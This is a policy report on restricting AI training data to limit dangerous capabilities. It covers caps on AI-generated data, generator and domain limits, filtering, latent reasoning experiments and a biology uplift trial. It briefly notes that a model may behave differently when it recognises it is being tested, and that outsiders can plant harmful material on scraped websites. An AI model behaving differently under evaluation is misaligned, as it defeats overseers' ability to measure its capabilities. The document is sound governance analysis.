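# Restricting AI training data to limit dangerous capabilities: AI-generated data, generator models and data domains

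## What is a restriction on training data, and why would anyone want one?

A restriction on training data is a rule about what material a developer may use to train an AI model. Privacy and copyright law already contain such rules, which protect the people whose data or work a developer might take. Newer proposals aim to keep models from gaining dangerous capabilities, abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or automating AI research. A single government could impose such a rule on the companies under its law, or several governments could adopt one through an international agreement.

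### How data gets into a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, whose values developers set through training. In the first and largest stage, pre-training, they feed the model text and adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a short word or part of one). Pre-training gives the model most of its knowledge. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI.

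Most leading companies disclose little about their training data, so the clearest information comes from developers who publish everything. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), for example, documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. It was then trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents, worked reasoning and records of AI agents carrying out tasks.

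Post-training then shapes the model with smaller, selected datasets or with rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies an environment, which is a set of tasks with an automatic check of success. The model attempts the tasks without an example answer to copy, and training strengthens the behaviour that passes the check. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning separately for five areas, including search and scientific reasoning, and then merged the results into one model. Its environments included a sandboxed computer and a simulated user. Environments are data only in a loose sense, but developers pay for them as they pay for data. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news report that the AI company Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments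 over the following year.

Much of the text in all these stages now comes from other models. AI-generated data, also called synthetic data, is training data that a model wrote or substantially rewrote. The generator model produces this data, and the student model trains on it. For example, the K2 Team collected about 250 million mathematics problems and had two generators, Qwen3-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, write out solutions with their reasoning. This produced about 1.2 trillion tokens of AI-generated data. The team did not check the solutions against reference answers, reasoning that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps. Across all subjects, about 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training data were synthetic, and the corpus for four of the six models totaled 22 trillion tokens.

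### Why data, when governments can already count chips

AI progress depends on computing power (compute), algorithms and data. So far governments have concentrated on compute. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations). *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) points out that compute is an attractive target because regulators can measure it and the chips come from a highly centralised supply chain. The paper was the first to present data as a point of control for dangerous capabilities in its own right.

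The trouble is that a limit on one input leaves developers free to improve the others. Researchers express this with a simple product:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

The efficiency gain is the factor by which better algorithms and data have cut the compute needed for a given level of capability. Suppose an agreement froze the largest permitted training run at 10²⁴ FLOP. If efficiency tripled each year, a run at the limit would after two years match a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP using today's methods. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, it would match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest runs as of 2025. The agreement would have to keep lowering its limit to hold capability steady.

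Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for progress from the two inputs other than compute, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The estimates behind that figure are shaky, and they come from years in which compute was growing fast. Some innovations seem to help mainly in very large training runs, so under a real cap on compute, this progress would probably be slower than the historical figure but would not stop.

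Beren Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data accounts for most of the gain. Millidge's main example is that Qwen3 performs far better than the much older Llama 2 despite an almost identical architecture and training setup, which leaves data as the obvious explanation. This was a judgement from experience, and Millidge proposed testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with compute fixed.

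In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an experiment of roughly this kind, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. It crossed public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, and simply adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. This second finding may matter more to a regulator, because it suggests that a ban on algorithmic research would not stop the gains from data.

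The numbers themselves are weak evidence. The biggest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about ten million times less than the largest commercial ones, and small models benefit more from careful data selection because they have less capacity to waste. The experiment also left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning, where much of the recent progress has happened.

Even so, the case for looking beyond compute does not depend on the exact split. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher (2026) argues that a durable halt to AI development would have to address compute, algorithms and data together, so that advances in one do not cancel limits on another. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that if ever-larger training runs bring diminishing returns, small models catch up with big ones, and regulators need targets other than total compute.

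Limiting data alone has the same weakness, because a developer could compensate by buying more chips or finding an algorithm that learns more from less data.

### Two aims that call for different rules

Some people want to restrict training data to keep particular pieces of knowledge out of models, while others want to limit how capable models become overall. A rule that serves one aim may do almost nothing for the other.

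The more modest aim is to keep specific hazardous knowledge out of models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats this as a matter of product design. If a model should not know how to assist a chemical attack, the intuitive remedy is to leave that material out of its training. The usual method is data filtering, in which a developer removes chosen material from a dataset before training, typically with an automatic classifier. Because the targeted material is narrow, the model should otherwise remain as useful as before. A company can filter its own data without waiting for a treaty.

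*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes two ways the law could regulate the use of sensitive training data. It could require developers who train on such data, such as specialised biological data, to report this and undergo evaluation. Alternatively, a government or private body could hold the data and give access only to vetted researchers. The later proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels develops this second idea for biology.

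The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* called filtering promising and cited early evidence that it works better against complex harmful abilities, such as assistance with weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. It also noted that filtering is difficult because training datasets are so large that nobody can be sure of catching every harmful document, and because some knowledge is both valuable and dangerous. For example, a model that codes well can also help with cyberattacks.

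Holding back general capability is a much larger undertaking, and it makes sense mainly as part of an agreement to halt or slow AI. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should preserve this option even if they see no need for it today. One of its reasons is that a model that is not catastrophic itself could speed up AI research and so help produce a successor that is. Preventing the training of such a model is safer than trying to contain it afterward, because containment means controlling all the hardware that could run it, which is substantially harder than restricting training. The best-developed plan of this kind for compute and research is the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

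For this larger aim, the data that matters is whatever makes models better, and most of it looks harmless. A filter for hazardous virology would correctly let through all the mathematics solutions from K2-Horizon, but a government trying to hold back reasoning ability might care about those solutions more than anything else in the corpus. Conversely, a strict cap on AI-generated text would not keep out virology papers written by humans.

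Restricting code can serve both aims. Scher mentions a possible rule limiting code to 5% of a model's training tokens, to prevent models that could automate AI research. Someone worried about cyberattacks might want a similar rule but might set a different limit.

### Scher's three candidate restrictions

Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, presented the 2026 paper at a workshop on technical AI governance. Its subject is verification: how governments could tell whether others were keeping to limits on AI research. Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms, from whistleblower programmes to lie detection. One of them is a review of training data for prohibited "data improvements". A data improvement is any change to the content, selection, form or order of training data that makes the resulting model more capable. Scher expects that an agreement would find such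 improvements hard to define, and suggests three possible ways around the problem:

- restrict the amount of AI-generated data;
- restrict which models may generate it;
- restrict which domains, or subjects, the data covers.

The paper names these three options in a single passage and does not develop them. The passage gives no percentage for the first restriction, no list of approved generators for the second and no list of subjects for the third. Throughout the paper, Scher also leaves open what research an agreement should prohibit. The options are therefore better read as starting points than as a policy proposal.

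Still, the three restrictions share a sensible motive: they replace a judgement about capability with a fact about the data's origin or subject that is easier to check, though that fact will sometimes be a poor guide to capability. Developers mostly find out whether one dataset is better than another by training models on both. A limit on how much of a dataset a model may have written, such as a tenth, at least concerns the dataset itself.

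K2-Horizon roughly illustrates what each restriction would mean in practice. A hypothetical 10% cap on AI-generated data would have ruled out its corpus as it stands. Under a list of permitted generators, the outcome would have depended on whether Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B were on it. A limit on domains could have removed the mathematics or the code, whether people or AI wrote it.

The restrictions also suit different aims. A cap on quantity suits slowing general progress, since it applies whatever the text is about. Limits on domains suit removing hazardous knowledge, although the 5% rule for code shows that they can also slow general progress. Rules about generators might help with either aim. Hausenloy and colleagues reason that a model without a dangerous capability could not write data that gives another model that capability. They add that this protects only against generators within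 the rules. Even with such generators, a developer may hold an early version that has the dangerous knowledge but none of the safeguards added before release, and that version can also write training data.

### Who handles the data, and why it is harder to control than chips

Each of these rules has to apply to some person or organization. Hausenloy and colleagues describe a data supply chain in which people produce data, other parties gather and clean it, and developers use it for pre-training and fine-tuning. Some systems also look up outside documents while in use, and evaluators need their own data to test the finished model. The table pairs the main actors with measures the paper discusses.

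| Actor | Examples | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data producers | Social media users, journalists, researchers | Put canary tokens (registered marker codes) in dangerous documents, so that developers can find and exclude them |
| Data aggregators | Common Crawl, Google, Meta | Disclose the sources of scraped material |
| Data processors | In-house teams, university departments | Filter out harmful content before training |
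| Model developers | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | Filter, report datasets to an auditor, protect them from theft |
| Data vendors | Scale AI, Surge AI, Shutterstock | Verify the identity of customers who request certain datasets |
| Evaluators | METR, Apollo Research, government institutes | Check that filters work as required |

Data is harder to restrict than chips, which are expensive physical objects that only one user can use at a time. One developer's use of a text leaves it just as available to everyone else, so regulators have no limited supply to ration. Once a text is online, it is difficult to keep particular people from getting it, and anyone who has it can make perfect copies at almost no cost. A regulator who recovers a leaked dataset cannot know how many copies remain.

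Data is also easy to hide. Training a large model takes a data centre with specialised hardware that outsiders might spot, but the training data that the K2 Team released for all six models comes to 21.6 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Hausenloy and colleagues add that a dataset can be encrypted or transferred covertly. They also note that developers who want to comply may still end up with harmful material in their training data, because outsiders can plant it on websites that developers are known to scrape.

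AI-generated data poses a more basic problem because it can bypass most of the supply chain. A developer with a capable generator can write its own training text in-house, with no vendor to check its identity and no website to carry a canary token. In 2024, Hausenloy and colleagues still considered synthetic data no viable replacement for human text. They cited estimates that suitable public data would run out between 2026 and 2032, and saw this shortage as a natural point of control because it would give leverage to whoever controlled access to more data. The 10 trillion synthetic tokens in K2-Horizon suggest that this leverage is weaker than it looked. In 2025, Caputo expected synthetic data to keep data from becoming the main obstacle to progress, though access to specialised sources might still matter for certain risky abilities. Generating trillions of tokens takes chips, however, so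 inspectors who already monitor chips are more likely to notice it than to notice a copied file.

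## Why is it hard to say which data adds a dangerous capability?

A rule against data that adds dangerous capabilities needs a way to identify that data. This is hard because training data comes from many sources and covers many subjects, and most of what makes a model dangerous also makes it useful. Nuclear weapons law deals with an easier case. Under the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act, which Scher cites as a precedent for controlling research ideas, information about weapon design is classified by default. That works because the subject is narrow and few people outside weapons programmes write about it.

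### Material with two uses

Maintainers can use a description of a software vulnerability to fix the program, but attackers can use it to find the weakness. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) point out that a code-writing model could turn an ordinary description like this into a working attack. They also note that chemists have used computers to design drugs since the 1980s. That work led to ritonavir, a treatment for HIV and COVID-19, but AI for designing biological agents is a standard example of an AI danger.

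A document's content does not show how a reader will use it. A classifier can detect that a text is about virology, but not whether the eventual user works on vaccines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists this dependence on context as one reason filtering is "deceptively difficult", along with cost, classifier errors and the many languages of internet text.

### Hazards that no single document contains

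Gupta and colleagues distinguish retrieval, in which a model returns something from its data, from derivation, in which it combines several items into something new. In their example of derivation, a model reads an introductory physics textbook and an introductory chemistry one and works out how to build a toy rocket. A censor who checked each book separately would find no rocket instructions in either.

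In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could recover a fact withheld from its training data. They gave five famous cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the city's approximate distance and direction from a known place at least 2,000 kilometres away, and none revealed that City 50337 was Paris. When they asked the model to name the cities, without showing it the distances or letting it reason in writing, it was right 56% of the time on average. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two.

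The researchers thought models of that time probably couldn't do this for hazardous knowledge, which would take much more complicated inference. Discovering a laboratory method that no document describes would also be harder than the test, because GPT-3.5 already had a great deal of information about Paris and only had to work out which city the code name meant.

In later work, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models invented facts in separate documents, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. All four models, including GPT-4o, could recall the individual facts, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. They usually answered correctly when allowed to reason step by step. They could also answer correctly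 without doing so if both facts had appeared in the same training document, or if one of the two was a real fact from pre-training.

Newer models are much better at combining facts, even without written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions that chain facts together, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, got 60% of them and 34% of the three-step questions right, helped by meaningless filler text before its answer. Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning directly and says there is a small chance that some of it was hidden. Models can also learn things about themselves that nobody wrote down. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites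 evidence that a model trained to behave in a certain way can describe that behaviour when asked.

For a regulator, the experiments with written reasoning probably matter most, since people normally let capable models reason before they answer. Removing a fact may achieve little if it follows in two steps from facts that remain in the data. A thorough censor would have to consider what each document implies in combination with all the others, which nobody can do for trillions of tokens. But these experiments involve cities, spouses and atomic numbers, so they don't show whether a model could reconstruct a long technical procedure in which many details have to be right.

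### The same dataset in different models

The effect of a dataset isn't fixed, even when its contents are known. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary web text mixed with biographies they had written of invented people. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, so the researchers could count how many of these facts each model had memorised.

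A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up a quarter of its training text. Its score began to climb steadily only when their share exceeded 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, which had four times as many biographies to learn, also scored near zero at 30% but reached 80% accuracy when the share was 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing.

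Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to someone packing a bag of limited size. The model's capacity goes wherever it most reduces the error in predicting text. In simplified form, biographies are worth storing only if

*r* × *b* > (1 − *r*) × *w*

where *r* is the biographies' share of the training text, *b* is how much the model's predictions of biographies improve per unit of capacity spent on them, and *w* is the same figure for web text. A larger model has already captured the most useful patterns in the web text, so *w* is lower and a smaller share of biographies is enough. The researchers found the same sudden jump in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and in a simple mathematical task.

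A regulator therefore cannot certify a dataset as harmless on the grounds that a small model learned nothing from it. There is also no obvious share of the data below which hazardous material can be ignored. Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the training text of OLMo 2, an openly documented model family, yet few would doubt that such models learn from encyclopaedias. Gupta and colleagues warn that large models can memorise and reproduce harmful items that make up a negligible part of their data, particularly if the items are unusual or duplicated.

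### Better data without new information

The bag-packing account also suggests ways to help a model learn more without adding new information to its training data. When Gu and colleagues randomly deleted some of the biographies, the model memorised more in total, because each remaining biography came up more often and became worth the space. Adding more compact rephrasings of the biographies had a similar benefit. Both methods also worked on real biographies from Wikipedia.

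The arrangement of the data also matters. In the experiment by Balesni and colleagues, models answered at chance level when two facts were in separate documents, but succeeded when both were in the same document. Developers can also choose the order of the data, as K2-Horizon's did when they saved their more carefully chosen material for after the main training run.

These techniques make it hard to write an agreement that prohibits data improvements. A ban on adding dangerous information would miss all of them, because an inspector who compared the old and new versions of a dataset would find only deletions. A ban on anything that improves the result would cover the removal of duplicates and spam, which every developer does as routine cleaning, and might even cover the deletion of good documents.

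### Four ways to define restricted data

A rule could define restricted data by what it contains, where it came from, what it does to a model or why the developer wanted it.

A regulator can restrict data by its contents, listing subjects or specific items for developers to remove. This can take little computing power. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a list of terms to pick out suspect documents and a classifier to judge them, and this filtering took under 1% of the computing power used to train the model. Filtering by list removes explicit material before training starts, but it misses knowledge that a model can infer and improvements that come from the data's format or arrangement. It will also remove much defensive research. The list must be precise for developers to know what to remove, but attackers can then learn from it which items experts consider most dangerous.

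A rule might exclude data by source, such as certain websites, text written after a certain date or text written by AI. Where good records exist, an inspector can check compliance without judging the science. However, the same information often turns up elsewhere. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on historical text under a simple rule meant to exclude anything written after a cutoff date. Its developers tested it with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The model generally behaved as if it knew nothing after its cutoff, but they concluded that the test could not rule out leaks. Even a correct answer about an earlier event might have come from a modern account that had slipped into the training data. A rule based on source can also exclude too much, since banning an archive would remove its harmless papers along with its hazardous ones.

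**Measured effect.** Train a model with the dataset and an otherwise identical one without it, then compare what they can do. If *C* is the score on a test of some dangerous capability, *D* the dataset in question, *R* the rest of the training data and *M* the size of the model, then

effect of *D* = *C*(*M*, *R* + *D*) − *C*(*M*, *R*)

This is the most accurate of the four definitions because it measures the change in capability that the others only estimate. It can identify a dataset that looks harmless but supplies a missing step, or one that adds capability by arranging known facts in a new way. But as the formula shows, each result applies only to one model size and one set of companion data.

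Few developers train a second large model just to learn what one dataset did, because it usually costs too much. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left viral genomes out of its data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed with them. For that paper, researchers trained much the same protein model at several sizes and levels of filtering so that they could compare the results. A complete test of 20 datasets that might interact would need a training run for every combination, which is 2²⁰, or just over a million runs. Small trial models would be cheaper, but the threshold that Gu and colleagues found means that a dataset can have no visible effect on a small model and a big effect on a large one.

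A more basic objection to the effect test is that it doesn't suit a rule that has to work before training. To learn whether a dataset is prohibited, somebody has to build the model that the rule is meant to prevent. Scher notes that the field lacks a strong basis for forecasting capabilities from training inputs instead, and that evaluators cannot currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The effect test is more useful for research, where experiments on smaller models can show which subjects and formats belong on a list of prohibited data.

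A rule based on purpose prohibits assembling data in order to give a model a dangerous ability. It covers papers, rewritten text and practice tasks, but not a hospital's use of virology data to train a model for diagnosis. It misses dangerous abilities that nobody intended, and a developer who has both a harmless and a dangerous purpose can hide the dangerous one. Enforcing the rule means investigating people, and Scher's catalogue of verification methods includes interviews with researchers and demands for meeting notes, code changes and records of computer use, all of which could serve as evidence. Purpose is nearly useless as a test for an agreement to hold back general capability. Developers choose almost all their data to make the model better, so the rule would cover almost everything.

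### One body of science in three forms

A developer could use several thousand published papers on engineering viruses, the sort of research that gene therapy depends on, in three ways. It could train a model on the papers themselves. It could have a generator model turn them into questions and answers with the reasoning written out, and train on those. Or it could build a reinforcement learning environment in which a model practises designing experiments and an automatic check rewards designs that agree with published results. The underlying science is the same each time, but the definitions treat the three forms quite differently.

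| Definition | Papers | Questions and answers with reasoning | Reinforcement learning environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Covered if the list names the field | Mostly covered, though short items give a classifier little to read | Task descriptions covered; the model's attempts do not exist until training begins |
| Source | Scientists and journals | A generator model working from the journals | The engineers who wrote the tasks, and the model in training |
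| Measured effect | Perhaps small, if the model has already read them | Probably larger, because facts recur in a form suited to answering questions | Possibly largest for practical tasks, and hardest to predict |
| Purpose | Hard to infer, since developers collect papers in bulk | Suggests that someone wanted a model that answers questions in this field | Fairly clear, since the automatic check shows which skill the developer wanted |

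The entries for measured effect are informed guesses, since no experiment here compares these three forms of the same science. If they are right, a rule on contents works best on the papers, which may add the least capability. It works worst on the environment, which may add the most, because the environment could contain almost no virology text if a simulator did the checking.

Classifying data by its source also gives odd results. A limit on AI-generated text might restrict the questions and answers, even though they contain no scientific information that is not in the papers. It is unclear how to classify human work that a generator has rewritten. In the environment, the model writes the text it learns from, so a rule based on inspecting finished datasets cannot be applied before training begins.

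### Measuring the danger itself

All of this assumes that *C* is a good measure of dangerous capability. It is usually a score on a written test, and leading models already outperform experts on some tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. But safety depends on whether the model lets a person do something harmful that they could not do without it.

The best public evidence on novices is the randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had received four hours of training in using such models. The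 five tasks modelled building a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had made them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further, and a larger proportion of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, which pooled all the tasks, AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62).

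So the trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It would probably have detected a very large effect, which the researchers had planned for by assuming success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without. It cannot rule out a moderate effect, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard sample-size calculation suggests that reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take over 300 people in each group.

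The result also doesn't cover trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and novices had little chance of noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn sterile technique by watching someone. In other ways the trial was easier than reality, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the result is weak evidence about the risk today.

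The trial also shows that the effect test is far from practical. Comparing a model with no model took eight weeks and a staffed laboratory. To learn what one dataset contributes, researchers would have to compare two models that differ only in that dataset. The difference would probably be smaller, so they would need even more people to detect it. Written tests are far cheaper to run, but this trial is a reason to doubt that they measure the right thing.

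### The case for regulating data anyway

Gupta and colleagues think data deserves at least as much attention as models. They argue that existing rules rest on poor definitions. Policy documents define "frontier" and "foundation" models differently, with some setting the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and others at 10²⁶. Size is also a weak guide to ability on a particular task. In a test of finding described objects in images, a model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7, while one with 3 billion scored 73.4. Any fixed threshold also becomes less useful as efficiency improves.

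They also argue that the content of training data limits what a model can do, however large the model is. Even an enormous model trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about chemical weapons. Removing dangerous data also prevents a problem before anyone spends money on training. Governments could build on existing laws that cover personal information, classified documents and child sexual abuse material.

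This argument is strongest for retrieval. A model is extremely unlikely to link a person to their social security number if no one gives it that information, and an inspector can recognise such a number on sight. The item itself is harmful, as with a classified document. Defining dangerous data by its contents works well in these cases and could probably extend to a short list of hazardous biological details.

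It is much weaker for derivation, which Gupta and colleagues call harder to measure and perhaps the greater concern. Existing data laws have no category for two textbooks that are harmless separately but hazardous together, or for a set of mathematics problems that makes a model better at planning. The Shakespeare example is true but of limited help, because there is no market for that model. Commercial models train on most of science, and the difficult decisions are about what to remove from a very broad collection. Data can also arrive after training, when a user pastes in a document or connects the model to a database. Gupta and colleagues count this as data too, but a restriction on training would not cover it.

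Their complaint about vague definitions also applies to their own proposal. "Data that contributes to risk" is no clearer than "frontier model", and a compute threshold at least gives inspectors a number they can agree on. They recognise this gap and call for future work on measuring how performance depends on both model size and data quality, which would be a practical version of the effect test.

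In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest that, for now, developers should be required to look for and remove data likely to contribute to dangerous capabilities, without specifying which data that is. Because the risks from training data are poorly understood, they expect overly specific requirements to be ineffective or even harmful. They also doubt that standard-setting bodies have the expertise, or the access to companies' datasets, to write a good list. Since they do not trust developers' incentives, they would combine the requirement with close oversight by regulators and outside experts.

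That seems sensible for one government regulating companies under its own law, particularly when the aim is to remove hazardous knowledge. It is poorly suited to an agreement between rival states, because each would have to trust the other's regulators to interpret "likely to contribute" honestly. Rival states may prefer one of the cruder limits that Scher suggests.

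## What would a limit on AI-generated training data cover?

Of Scher's three suggestions, a limit on the amount of AI-generated data looks the easiest to write down. A 10% cap, for example, would apply to a simple ratio:

share = AI-generated tokens ÷ all training tokens

Developers use AI at almost every stage of preparing training data, so the rule must specify which of these uses count as generating it. An inspector could then calculate the AI-generated share by dividing the amount of AI-generated data by the total, if both were known.

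### How AI gets into a dataset

A limit on AI-generated training data would most clearly cover text that a model writes from scratch. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had a model write textbook chapters from keywords and outlines taken from web pages. Any definition of AI-generated data would have to include these chapters, because no person wrote the sentences.

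Rephrasing is harder to classify. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had models turn web pages into tables, tutorials, question-and-answer lists and math word problems. They note that an earlier project, Nemotron-CC, rephrased two trillion tokens of web text. In most of these formats, the facts come from the original author and the wording from the model. Machine translation is similar, since it replaces every word but ideally preserves the content.

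Reasoning traces are worked solutions to problems, such as the 1.2 trillion tokens that two models generated for K2-Horizon. A person may have written the problem, but a model generated nearly all of the text.

A model can also shape a dataset by selecting text, without writing any of it. Niklaus and colleagues selected their best web text from FineWeb, a large public collection, using a classifier that relies on Meta's Llama 3 to score pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A small model averaged 11.82 out of 100 on twelve benchmarks when it trained on pages scoring 4 or 5, and 8.83 when it trained on pages scoring 0 or 1. People presumably wrote most of these pages, but a regulator trying to limit general capability would have good reason to care about how a model was used to select them.

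Some uses of AI-generated data have little to do with capability. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), for instance, describes a method in which a model rewrites documents to remove personal details or toxic content. A cap that counted every cleaned document as AI-generated would give developers a reason not to clean their data. A cap without exceptions would also restrict generating examples of attacks to train models to withstand them, which Thakur and Hausenloy (2025) recommend in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data*.

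### AI text that is already on the web

Developers also collect AI text unintentionally. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of it is on the web. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, dated January 2019 to August 2026. They ran AI detectors on the pages and corrected the totals for the detectors' errors, which they estimated using text of known origin and pages older than ChatGPT.

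By August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It was 32.8% for pages only in English, 17.0% for pages with no English, and about 6% for pages on .gov and .edu sites.

These are shares of pages, not of tokens, and a page counts even if AI only edited it. Developers also discard much of what they collect, so the share in a finished corpus could be higher or lower. But a developer who trained only on recent English web pages might well break a 10% cap without generating any text itself. Using only pages from before 2022 would mostly avoid the problem, but the model would know nothing about recent events. The developer can't reliably delete the AI pages either, because detectors that give a good estimate for the whole web still misjudge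 individual pages.

A rule could exempt AI text that the developer found on the web. But a company could then get around the cap by publishing the text it generates, or paying someone else to, and then collecting it.

### Reinforcement learning also trains on AI output

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason and use computers. The model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so a ban on training with AI-written text, taken literally, would also ban reinforcement learning for language models.

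*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods, uses "synthetic generation" only for data that models produce without feedback from an environment. An agreement could adopt this definition and exempt reinforcement learning, but developers could easily move text from one category to the other. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem 100 times and gets it right ten times. If the developer uses the attempts to update the model straight away, this is reinforcement learning. If the developer instead saves the ten correct solutions in a file and fine-tunes the model on them a week later, the model learns much the same thing, but the file is an AI-generated dataset.

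Exempting reinforcement learning would leave a large gap, while including it would turn a limit on data into a limit on a whole method of training. Inspectors would also have to count the model's attempts from the training logs, since the attempts don't exist before training.

AI can write the tasks as well. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can write training tasks of the right difficulty for a particular model. It also describes Absolute Zero, a 2025 system in which one model both proposes tasks and solves them. The tasks may contain very few tokens, so a cap that didn't count the model's attempts to solve them would hardly affect this kind of training, even though no person wrote the questions or the answers.

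### One corpus, several answers

The table uses a hypothetical corpus of 15 trillion tokens. In each row, the last column gives the share of the corpus that counts as AI-generated if the definition includes that row and every row above it.

| Part of the corpus | Trillions of tokens | AI-generated share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | 0.2 | 1.3% |
| Rephrased web pages | 1.0 | 8.0% |
| Translations | 0.5 | 11.3% |
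| Unlabelled AI text from the web | 0.2 | 12.7% |
| Human text that a model selected | 3.0 | 32.7% |
| Other human text | 10.1 | Not AI-generated |

Under a 10% cap, this corpus passes if only reasoning traces and rephrased pages count as AI-generated, but fails if translations count too. Under the widest definition, its share of AI-generated data is more than three times the cap. Negotiators who agreed on the cap without defining AI-generated data would therefore have settled very little.

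Even with a fixed definition, a developer can lower the share of AI text without removing any. Suppose the first four rows count, for a total of 1.9 trillion tokens. Adding 4 trillion tokens of human text brings the corpus to 19 trillion and the share to 10%. Training on the larger corpus would take about 27% more compute, so this would be unattractive if the agreement also limited compute.

It would be easier to remove about 0.45 trillion tokens of AI text, and the developer would drop whatever helped least, which might be most of the translations and none of the reasoning traces. A 10% cap on a corpus of this size would allow 1.5 trillion tokens of reasoning traces, more than all the mathematics solutions in K2-Horizon. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to limit reasoning ability.

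The rule would also have to specify which stage of training it applies to. If the developer trained on only the 0.2 trillion tokens of reasoning traces in a final stage, the traces would make up 100% of that stage's data but only 1.3% of all the training data.

Separate limits for each type of data, set in tokens instead of percentages, would deal with both problems. But to set them, a regulator would need to judge how much capability each type adds, which a simple cap was supposed to avoid.

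### What a cap would cost developers

The best evidence on how much AI-generated text is useful comes from Kang and colleagues, who trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with three kinds of AI-generated text: pages rewritten in clear, encyclopaedic prose, pages rewritten as questions and answers, and textbook chapters. They trained models on each kind alone and mixed with web text, then measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting text it had not seen.

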